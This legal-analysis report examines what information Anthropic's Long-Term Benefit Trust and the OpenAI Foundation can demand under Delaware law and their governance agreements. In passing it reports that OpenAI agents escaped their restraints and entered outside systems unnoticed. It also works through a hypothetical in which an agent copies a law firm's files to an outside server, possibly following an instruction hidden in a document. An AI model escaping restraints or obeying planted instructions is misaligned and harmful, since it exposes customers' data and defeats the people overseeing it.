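# Information rights of trusts and foundations overseeing AI companies

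## The two oversight bodies and the powers they hold

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), are for-profit companies whose boards are each overseen by an outside body. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a handful of trustees, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Each body is responsible for holding its company to a mission. Anthropic's mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone.

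Neither body runs its company from day to day, so both depend on other people for nearly everything they know about it. Their legal position determines what information they are entitled to demand.

### The public benefit corporation

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, and the directors choose and oversee the chief executive. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said this arrangement ties directors to stockholders, because only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

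A public benefit corporation is less bound to its stockholders' interests in only one respect, its directors' duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a public sale of shares, states that duty. The directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the company's charter. In 2023, Anthropic had described this balancing only as something Delaware law allowed its directors to do.

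Being a public benefit corporation does not change who elects and removes a company's directors. A board that gave the public interest no weight would still answer only to stockholders, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for wanting something more. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a similar remedy, in which a body whose own purpose is the company's mission holds a special class of stock with power over board seats.

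### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Trustees usually manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Trust is instead a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows, and its trustees manage it to achieve an aim. The detailed account of how it works is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed and drafted the Trust. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so statements about the Trust's internal rules rely on their account.

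The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Because the Trust has no beneficiary to enforce that purpose, the agreement gives the role to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. This is slightly odd, since it allows the company to sue its own overseers.

The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five. An additional administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, handles formalities that keep the Trust under Delaware law. Voting trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees as of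 October 21: Bernanke, Stubbs, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Only Shah remains from the original group. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which by October 2026 was a single share. The share has no economic rights and no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the Trust elect and remove the "Class T directors."

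That power grew in stages. At first the Trust could fill one of five seats, with a second and then a third to follow as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years regardless. The board has since grown to seven. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked through the company's amended certificate and counted four seats for the Trust, two for the common stockholders and one for the holders of preferred stock. According to loops, the common stockholders' directors on October 7 were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred seat. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings; Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic announced in April as the Trust's appointee; and Chris Liddell, whom loops assigned to the Trust by elimination. Jay Kreps had resigned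 from the fourth seat in May, and the Trust had not yet replaced him.

In October, the Trust had a majority of the board's seats but not of its sitting directors, because one of the Trust's seats was vacant. The prospectus therefore refers to a majority of the "authorized" members. Three Trust directors sat with three others, and under the certificate the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The Trust can gain a majority of the sitting directors at any time by filling the vacant seat. Once the share offering closes, the other directors will depend on the votes of a company belonging to Anthropic's founders.

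Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, Kahn reported. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Neither the lawyers' account nor loops's description of the certificate includes a power that would let the Trust stop the release of a model. To do that, it would have to persuade or replace directors.

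### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's Attorney General, who represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, opened a review in October 2024, and she and her California counterpart pressed for a different plan. In the restructuring OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

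The conditions are public in two documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI (the California memorandum) is a signed agreement, available in full. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), summarizes the commitments behind the Delaware Attorney General's statement of no objection (the Delaware statement). The two sets of terms largely match.

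At the closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also held a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A stake of that size would not control the company by itself; Microsoft's was slightly larger, at roughly 27%. Control comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic has a non-voting class of the same name, with no connection to this one.)

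As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. The California memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's original plan, calls the removal power non-exclusive. Transformer's news account, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, says the Foundation has the sole power to do both, which goes further than the memorandum.

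OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or corporate governance guidelines, sell the company or material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval to issue most new stock that would carry votes on directors.

OpenAI's page lists eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first five trustees.

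The Foundation acts on safety through a committee of its board, the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter chairs it, Christiano has joined it, and Nakasone is a member, according to Inside Philanthropy. A September 2024 board resolution put the committee in charge of overseeing and reviewing how OpenAI handles safety and security in developing and deploying models. The California memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee may require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Trust has no direct power of this kind.

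According to the memorandum, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest," and the same rule applies to the committee's members. The opening pages of Anthropic's prospectus describe a duty to balance all three interests, with no such exception for safety and security.

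The scope of the mission-only rule is unclear because the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues." If managers brought a launch date to OpenAI Group's board as a commercial question and left out a worrying test result, the directors would weigh revenue in good faith without knowing that the rule applied.

### Director, stockholder and trustee

Directors take part in the company's decisions. They receive the board's papers, question managers in meetings and owe duties to the corporation, and they need wide access to information for this work. Stockholders as such have no part in running the company, but they can vote and have a limited right to inspect company records on a formal demand. Trustees owe duties to the trust, and their office does not in itself give them a role in the company's decisions. Any right they have to ask something of the company comes from the stock they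 hold or from a contract.

Shah and the other trustees are therefore in the position of a stockholder with an unusual contract. None of them is listed as an Anthropic director, so none automatically receives board papers.

The Foundation is also a stockholder of OpenAI Group, but most of its directors sit on OpenAI Group's board too. Taylor chairs both boards and can see the company's papers as one of its directors. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Members of the same committee can therefore have different claims to the same document. According to OpenAI's account of the boards, Nakasone has a claim as a director of OpenAI Group, while Kolter's claim rests on the restructuring agreements.

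### Asking and being told

A request right entitles its holder to information when it asks, while a reporting duty requires the company to send information without being asked.

Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust's agreement with Anthropic lets trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may refuse on certain grounds. The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain key actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

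OpenAI's clearest reporting duty is to Kolter, the committee's chair. Under the California memorandum, he "will receive" all information regularly shared with OpenAI Group's board, plus anything else the board gets about AI safety and security. The Foundation's approval rights probably also work as a rough reporting duty, since OpenAI Group can hardly get consent to a sale without disclosing it.

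A right to request information is useful only if its holder thinks to ask the right questions. A trustee who has not heard about a failed safety test has no particular reason to ask for the results. A reporting duty does not require the recipient to suspect anything, but it covers only what its wording specifies. According to both published descriptions, the notices that Anthropic owes the Trust concern deliberate corporate actions, which do not include an accident during training. Kolter's entitlement is broader, but it depends on what OpenAI Group's board receives, so he may not learn of a finding that managers keep from the board.

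Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how a lack of information can weaken strong oversight powers. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported a series of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. Сизов's fuller Ukrainian version of the report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), adds that the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

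While the incidents went unnoticed, they gave the committee no reason to halt a release and the Foundation no reason to remove OpenAI Group's directors, though each had the power to do so. Kolter's right to board information would not have helped at this stage, because it covers only what the company's board knows, and even the company's own researchers did not know about the incidents.

If managers took the incident to OpenAI Group's board after a researcher noticed it, Kolter was entitled to hear of it. If managers did not, someone on the committee would have had to ask about it. It is unclear how soon the committee heard. When Сизов wrote, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of the company's approach to safety after them.

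## What Delaware law gives a stockholder or trustee by default

Without special agreements, the Trust and the Foundation would have only the rights that Delaware law gives any stockholder. The main one is the right to demand books and records under section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Since 2025, that right has covered little beyond board records.

### Making a demand

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any stockholder demand to inspect a company's books and records, even a registered holder of a single share with no economic value. The trustees could therefore make a demand using their one Class T share, and the Foundation could use its Class N stock or the rest of its stake.

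The stockholder must make the demand in writing, under oath and in good faith, and must have a "proper purpose," meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a stockholder. It must also describe the purpose and the records it seeks with "reasonable particularity," and the records must relate specifically to the purpose. In *Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, Magistrate Wright (2025) required only enough particularity for the company to understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for.

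Proper purposes include valuing one's shares and investigating possible mismanagement. *What Are Books and Records* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists mere curiosity, a fishing expedition and disagreement with a board decision as examples of improper purposes.

A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Magistrate Mitchell called this Delaware's lowest burden of proof in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (2026). The stockholder needs some evidence that wrongdoing is possible, but doesn't have to show that it is likely. Press reports may help supply that evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order in favor of a Paramount stockholder whose demand followed news reports about a blocked sale. The court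 accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that arose after the demand.

The Trust would have trouble choosing a purpose for inspecting records. Its share has no economic rights, so the Trust has little reason to value it. The share exists to elect directors, so checking how directors handle safety before deciding whether to keep them seems reasonably related to the Trust's interest as a stockholder. Anthropic could answer that the trustees only disagree with the board about risk, or that they are acting for humanity and not as a stockholder. The Moran, Dayforce and Paramount cases all involved ordinary investors, so they do not settle whether the Trust's purpose would be proper.

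The company has five business days to reply. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection. Wright put the court's target for these cases at 60 to 90 days. The Moran case took almost six months from complaint to report, even though the company never defended the case.

The Dayforce case took even longer. Investors in Dayforce, a payroll software company, wanted to investigate its $12.3 billion sale. The first investor served a demand on September 30, 2025, and Mitchell ruled on August 6, 2026, almost nine months after the stockholders had approved the sale. The losing side could still file objections to the magistrate's report. An AI company could finish testing a model and release it in much less time.

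### What the 2025 amendments left

Before 2025, section 220 did not define "books and records." Courts usually allowed inspection of the charter, bylaws, board minutes and related board papers. In KT4 Partners v. Palantir (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court also allowed inspection of emails. Goodwin cites the case as an example of broader access in particular circumstances. Morris James (2026), another law firm, notes in its account of a case against The Trade Desk that access to informal materials such as emails was already the exception under the old law.

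Senate Bill 21 replaced this case law with a fixed list. It took effect on March 25, 2025, and Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the old rules survive only for demands and lawsuits dating from February 17 of that year or earlier. "Books and records" now means nine things:

- the certificate of incorporation
- the current bylaws
- minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents to action without a meeting, from the past three years
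- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- minutes of board and board committee meetings, and records of their actions
- materials given to the board or its committees "in connection with actions taken"
- annual financial statements for the past three years
- agreements under section 122(18), which give stockholders certain control rights
- directors' and officers' independence questionnaires

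The statute sets no time limit for board minutes and papers, but Wright allowed only three years of them in the Moran case. The company may impose reasonable confidentiality terms and redact passages not specifically related to the stockholder's purpose.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's unpublished agreement with the Trust is a section 122(18) agreement. If it is, any Anthropic stockholder with a proper purpose could ask to see it.

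A court can order a company to produce other records in two situations. One is when the company has no minutes or annual financial statements, in which case the court may order their "functional equivalent." Wright took this to mean documents that give substantially the same information. The exception does not cover missing board papers.

The other route, subsection (g), covers any kind of record but is much harder to use. The stockholder must have a "compelling need" for the particular records and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are "necessary and essential" to its purpose. Previously, the stockholder had to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

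Wright took the meaning of "compelling need" from cases about lawyers' confidential working papers. The records must be pivotal to the stockholder's purpose, and the information must be unavailable elsewhere. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes a similar approach in Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, a dispute over records for valuing shares. Wright also held that a stockholder need not identify each document by details such as author and date, which an outsider could rarely do.

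Moran won nearly everything he asked for, including tax returns and valuation records, but largely because the company had defaulted and the court took his allegations as true. Dayforce contested its investors' demand, and Mitchell ordered it to hand over financial forecasts that the board had reviewed but refused the investors informal communications among directors and officers. Morris James describes a similar result in a case against Amazon, where the Court of Chancery ordered the company to produce only formal board materials.

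These limits look settled for now. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of Senate Bill 21 in February 2026. Wright had already noted that the challenge did not target the changes to section 220. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, none of which is section 220.

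The law firm Duane Morris describes a decision that left open whether a stockholder can sign away its section 220 rights. If either body's private agreements contain such a waiver, a court might or might not enforce it.

### Demanding the evaluation logs of an unreleased model

Suppose the trustees hear that an unreleased Anthropic model behaved dangerously in testing. They use their Class T share to demand the evaluation logs, which record the tasks testers gave the model, its responses and the scores. Suppose also that a court accepts their purpose. The table applies the statute's wording to the records they might want.

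| Record | Within the nine categories? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a board meeting that discussed the tests | Yes | The list covers all board minutes |
| A summary of results that the board used when approving the release | Yes | It is a board paper connected with an action |
| Full logs attached to that summary | Yes | They are also board papers, though the company may redact unrelated parts |
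| A briefing to the board that led to no decision | Unclear | The board may have taken no "action" |
| A report to a safety committee made up of employees | No | It is not a committee of the board |
| Logs that stayed with the testing team, and the team's messages about them | No | The list does not cover working records |

The trustees would have the most trouble getting information before a release, when it would be most useful. If the board has not yet considered the model, there may be no minutes or board papers about it. If the board discussed the tests without keeping minutes, the trustees could ask for notes of the discussion as a functional equivalent. The logs would probably not qualify, because they record how the model behaved, not what the directors said or decided.

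The trustees would need subsection (g) to get logs that never reached the board. The Dayforce investors failed partly because they could not show that the informal records they wanted existed. The trustees could probably show that test logs exist, since a testing team has to record its results.

Trustees would find it harder to prove that they need the test logs. In the Dayforce case, Mitchell held that the formal board materials and public filings were enough to investigate the chief executive's future role, even though those documents might not show when or how the company had decided it. A court could likewise find that a board summary of the tests was enough. The trustees would have a much better case if an employee testified that the summary omitted or misstated a dangerous result, because only the logs could then show what had happened, although the trustees would already know the most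 important fact from the employee.

A director could request the same logs far more easily. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives directors access to the nine categories and to "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company objects, it must prove the purpose is improper. A director elected by the Trust could therefore demand the logs, but whether that director could share them with the trustees is a separate question.

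### The public-benefit statement and the right to sue

Under section 366, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation must also send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

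The Trust would receive this statement without asking, but the board chooses the standards for measuring progress. A board that measured progress by research grants and customers served could apparently satisfy the section without mentioning a failed safety test. The charter or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication or outside certification, but the statute does not.

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the directors' balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

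The Trust would not meet this threshold on its own. Its one share would amount to 2% of the company only if no more than 50 shares were outstanding. The $2 million alternative would not help after a listing either, because a share with no economic rights is unlikely to have a market value close to that. An investor with $2 million of listed Anthropic stock could meet the ownership test even though the Trust, which elects most of the board, could not. The Trust could still join a suit with other stockholders, because the section counts the plaintiffs' holdings together.

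The Foundation's large stake in OpenAI Group should let it pass easily.

Being unable to sue should not stop the Trust from inspecting records. Mitchell quoted an earlier Delaware Supreme Court ruling that stockholders need not prove that the wrongdoing they want to investigate is "actionable." The Trust can also use what it finds to decide whether to replace directors, which it can do without going to court.

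A plaintiff who met the threshold would still have a weak claim against most boards. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested, and if the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The plaintiff's best argument is probably that the directors were not informed. If managers kept a dangerous test result from the board, the plaintiff could argue that the directors approved a release without the information they needed, but the plaintiff would first have to learn about the result.

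### What trust law adds

Trust law gives the trustees no further right to company records. Section 3556 of title 12, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an "enforcer" hold the trustees of a purpose trust to its terms. If the trust agreement names no enforcer, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, someone with more than a general public interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The section concerns the trustees' own conduct and does not mention the records of a company whose stock the trust holds.

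Trustees have a duty of care, which may oblige them to ask questions. Section 3302, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 33. Administrative Provisions*, requires people managing property for another's benefit to act as a prudent person familiar with such matters would. Their investment decisions are judged by what they "knew or should have known." For the Trust, this suggests that trustees should look into how directors have handled safety before reelecting them. The company would still have no duty to answer the trustees' questions.

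It is uncertain how strictly the duty binds Anthropic's trustees. The words "for the benefit of another" are hard to apply to a trust that has no beneficiary. Section 3303 also lets a trust agreement reduce or remove the duty, though the agreement cannot excuse willful misconduct. The Trust's agreement, which might do so, is unpublished.

### A nonprofit's directors and its subsidiary's records

Section 220 gives a Foundation director no clear right to OpenAI Group's records. It lets a director examine "the corporation's" records, which for a Foundation director means the Foundation's. Those would include anything OpenAI Group has sent the Foundation.

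The section expressly gives stockholders some access to the records of their company's subsidiaries, but its provision on directors' rights does not mention subsidiaries. The wording therefore does not settle whether a Foundation director has a right to inspect OpenAI Group's records. OpenAI Group could argue that the legislature left subsidiaries out on purpose. A Foundation director could answer that overseeing OpenAI Group is a large part of the job, and that "other corporate records" should include any the Foundation has the power to obtain.

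This hardly matters for most of the Foundation's directors, because they also sit on OpenAI Group's board and can use a director's right there. Kolter and Christiano are not on that board. If OpenAI Group refused to share a test result with them and they had no special agreement to rely on, their safest course would be to have the Foundation make a demand as a stockholder, under the same limits the trustees would face.

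## Anthropic's trust: the agreement to request information

Anthropic's trustees also have a contract with the company, so they do not have to depend on section 220. The contract lets them request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, including records that never reached the board. Anthropic can refuse on certain grounds, two of which Morley and colleagues named in 2023: protecting confidential customer information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort.

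The lawyers' account is only a summary. Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October 2026 with its share offering documents, but a published list of the exhibits includes no separate agreement on information. If the filed trust agreement has terms on information, they override the summary wherever the two differ.

### What the trustees can ask for

"Any information" covers much more than the nine kinds of record in section 220. Trustees could ask for raw test results, a draft risk report or the messages of the team that ran an evaluation. Morley and colleagues don't mention an oath or a requirement to show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. The trustees also request information to further the Trust's purpose, so they avoid the argument over whether they are acting as a stockholder.

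That purpose limits what the trustees can request, but it is as broad as the company's own, and most important company records relate to it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The purpose's vagueness probably helps the trustees get information, because they can connect almost any serious question to it.

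Commercial records could qualify too. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. The trustees might reasonably want to see the targets, because a company close to missing one has a reason to release a model early.

"Reasonably appropriate" is also an easier test to meet than section 220(g)'s, which requires records to be "necessary and essential." Trustees would not have to show that they cannot do their job without a particular file. But "reasonably" probably means that their own opinion is not enough, so Anthropic could resist a request for, say, a junior salesperson's personnel file.

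Although the trust's power is only to "request" information, the contract almost certainly obliges Anthropic to answer, since the company would not otherwise need grounds for withholding. Morley and colleagues do not say how quickly Anthropic must answer, or whether one trustee can make a request alone, which would matter if only one of them was worried.

### The right to resources

The trustees can request resources on the same terms as information. Morley and colleagues do not define "resources," which could naturally cover money for outside advisers and the time of Anthropic's staff, and perhaps access to a model or the computing power to test one.

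The Trust probably needs this help, because its share pays no dividends that could fund an investigation. If the trustees obtained a million lines of test logs, they would also need someone to search them.

An Anthropic engineer helping the trustees would know the systems but might report to the managers whose decisions the trustees were examining. An outside expert would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to give them access to the records. It is unclear from the lawyers' summary whether the trustees can choose an expert and have Anthropic pay.

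### Grounds for refusal

Anthropic's customers give its models private material that the company has promised to protect. Under Anthropic's terms for American schools, for example, a school's content is the school's confidential information. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under those terms. The terms also restrict whom Anthropic can share it with. Helping trustees assess Anthropic's directors is not obviously a permitted use, so a trustee who asked for pupils' conversations could be asking Anthropic to break a promise to the school.

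It is less clear how much else Anthropic could withhold along with the customer's data. If one page of a 200-page incident report names a customer, the company might claim it can withhold the whole report. But the lawyers' wording fits a narrower reading better, because they describe the purpose of withholding as "preserving confidential customer information," and withholding the other 199 pages would not do that.

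The ground of expense or effort is hard to meet as the lawyers word it, because the burden must be "clearly unreasonable" and must "manifestly" exceed the benefit to the Trust. A tedious request would not qualify, nor would one whose burden seemed only slightly greater than its benefit. Expense alone would rarely justify a refusal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the filing as showing that the company has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could more plausibly object to a request that would take a safety team off its work for a month.

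To apply this test, someone has to estimate how much the trustees would benefit from a record they have not seen. Managers who sincerely think an incident was trivial will estimate that the benefit is small, and the trustees may need the record itself to prove them wrong.

Another question is which costs count. Suppose handing over some test results would take an afternoon, but the results might lead the Trust's directors to delay a launch worth billions of dollars. "Expense or effort" most naturally means the work of finding and delivering the results, so the lost sales should not count. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. Managers facing such a delay would have a strong motive to read the exception broadly.

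Morley and colleagues give the two grounds as examples, so the contract may contain others. Candidates include security, communications with the company's lawyers, and business partners' secrets. Google's revenue targets would be hard to describe as customer information, since Google is providing the money in that agreement.

If the contract has a fixed list of grounds for refusal, the trustees could check each refusal against it, but if the list is open-ended, Anthropic could think of a new reason after seeing the request. The summary does not mention any duty to tell the trustees that something is missing. Without such a duty, they could receive an incomplete file and believe they had everything.

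### Advance notice of major actions

The Trust's right to advance notice comes from the certificate of incorporation, not the contract, and belongs to the holder of the Class T stock. According to Morley and colleagues, it covers certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization.

Transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, the two examples that loops took from the September 2026 certificate, could put something important beyond the Trust's reach. For instance, another company that received a model could run it without answering to Anthropic's board. loops presumes that the Trust gets notice so that it can act through its directors to prevent such a transfer.

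An ordinary product release is probably not a "transfer," because Anthropic keeps the model and sells access to it. If so, the Trust would get notice before Anthropic transferred a powerful model to another company, but not necessarily before it offered millions of customers access to the same model.

The only known notice period is for share transfers, and it comes from an older certificate. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, cites a clause giving the Trust five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sells or transfers stock with 50% or more of the total votes. The writer would have preferred a threshold of 2% but did not know what that would cost the company. loops gives no notice period for the current certificate, and neither account gives one for the transfer of a model.

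Five calendar days is a short period. If Anthropic gave notice on a Friday, the period would end on Wednesday, and the Trust might also have to fill its vacant board seat in that time.

The lawyers and loops don't mention any evidence that must accompany a notice. Anthropic might notify the trustees of a planned model transfer without sending them the model's test results or an assessment of the recipient's security. The trustees could request both, but the lawyers' summary gives no deadline for an answer. Anthropic could therefore give proper notice and still deliver the evidence after the transfer, unless the Trust's directors persuaded the board to wait.

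Some press coverage describes the Trust as having more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important company decisions. Neither the lawyers nor loops describes a general veto.

The notice terms may change when the share offering closes. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the closing. Rijo counts five charter and bylaw documents among the exhibits, and these probably include the certificate that will replace the September version.

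### An incident log that contains customer data

Suppose a law firm uses an Anthropic agent to sort case files, and the agent copies some of them to an outside server without permission. Anthropic's monitoring software raises an alert, and staff shut the agent down 40 minutes after the copying began. The trustees hear about it and ask for the full logs.

The request should easily count as reasonably appropriate, because an agent acting without permission is directly relevant to whether Anthropic is developing AI responsibly. The dispute would be over what Anthropic could remove from the log. The table applies the lawyers' description of the customer-information ground to each part of the log.

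| Part of the log | Could Anthropic withhold it? | Would redaction solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Case files and clients' names | Yes | Mostly, if labels such as "Client A" replace the names and the files' text comes out |
| The law firm's instructions to the agent | Probably | Only partly, because the exact wording may show whether the firm caused the copying |
| The agent's commands and their times | Only where they contain client data | Yes |
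| The agent's written reasoning | Only where it repeats client data | Usually, though heavy cuts could make it hard to follow |
| Monitoring alerts and staff messages | Only where they contain client data | Yes, with few cuts |

Trustees could still see from the redacted log when the agent first contacted the server, how long the monitoring software took to detect the contact, and what the staff did next. That may be all they need to judge the company's response.

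If the cause lay in the case files, redacting them could remove the explanation. For example, one of the documents might have contained a hidden instruction telling the agent to send copies elsewhere. Anthropic could ask the law firm for permission to show the passage to the trustees. It could also let an outside expert read the passage in confidence and report on it, and the trustees could ask Anthropic to pay the expert as a resource.

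Anthropic might also object to the amount of work. If the log had 300,000 entries and a lawyer had to check each one by hand, the company would have a fair argument against preparing all of them. The trustees could narrow their request to the 40 minutes of copying and the hour before it, and software could make the first round of cuts. Two engineers might then finish in three days. That much work would hardly be clearly unreasonable for an incident this serious.

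Morley and colleagues do not say who decides what is reasonable. Anthropic would decide first, because it has the logs and would redact them. The trustees could object, but they could not tell whether a blacked-out line hid a client's name or an engineer's admission that the alert had come late. They could ask for an independent person to compare the redacted logs with the originals. If the two sides still disagreed, a court would ordinarily interpret the contract, unless its terms send disputes elsewhere.

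### What Anthropic has published

For three years, outsiders had to judge the Trust mainly from summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the Trust's details and argued that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The same writer then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. The certificate answered some questions about voting thresholds, but the writer concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that other crucial answers were in the trust agreement. The writer asked Anthropic to publish that agreement, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any big concerns.

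loops repeated the request on October 7, 2026, and added a second document, a "Voting Agreement" that the certificate implies the Trust has joined. loops thought it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On October 22, Bilanz was still describing a Trust whose governing terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint directly. Its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, stressed that the trustees were independent and had no financial interest in the company. Its lawyers called the Trust a "modest experiment" and said it needed some flexibility. These are reasons to trust the trustees and to let the rules change, but they do not explain why the rules had to be private. In the foreword to its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged owing the public "an honest accounting of our work," and the report ends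 with a commentary from the Trust.

The share-offering filing of October 26 was a more substantial response. Rijo lists 33 exhibits, including "the trust and founder agreements" as numbers 99.1 and 99.2. Critics can now check the trust agreement, including how stockholders can change it. This matters because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

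The filing may not settle the questions about information. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust's power to elect and remove directors, but not its right to information from the company. Rijo's list includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing described as an agreement on the trustees' access to information. The access terms might be in the trust agreement or the stockholders' agreement, or Anthropic might have left them out.

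The October papers may not be final, because companies commonly amend a registration statement before selling shares and can add exhibits when they do. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists November 10 as the start of its roadshow, the presentations to investors, and on November 16 Ortutay reported that the company still planned to go public that month. If no version includes the access terms, the public account of the trustees' request right is still the few sentences that Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023.

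## The OpenAI Foundation: three agreed routes to information

The published terms of OpenAI's restructuring give the Foundation three routes to information about OpenAI Group. The Safety and Security Committee approves some of the company's actions, the committee's chair observes the company's board meetings, and the company must supply staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. The terms do not give the Foundation a general right to request information like the one Anthropic's trustees have.

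### The memorandum and the unpublished contracts

Only the California Attorney General and the Foundation are parties to the Attorney General's memorandum. In effect, the Foundation promised California that OpenAI Group, which it controls, would accept certain duties. OpenAI Group is not a party itself, so if it refused to hand over information, the Foundation would probably have to rely on its separate contracts with the company.

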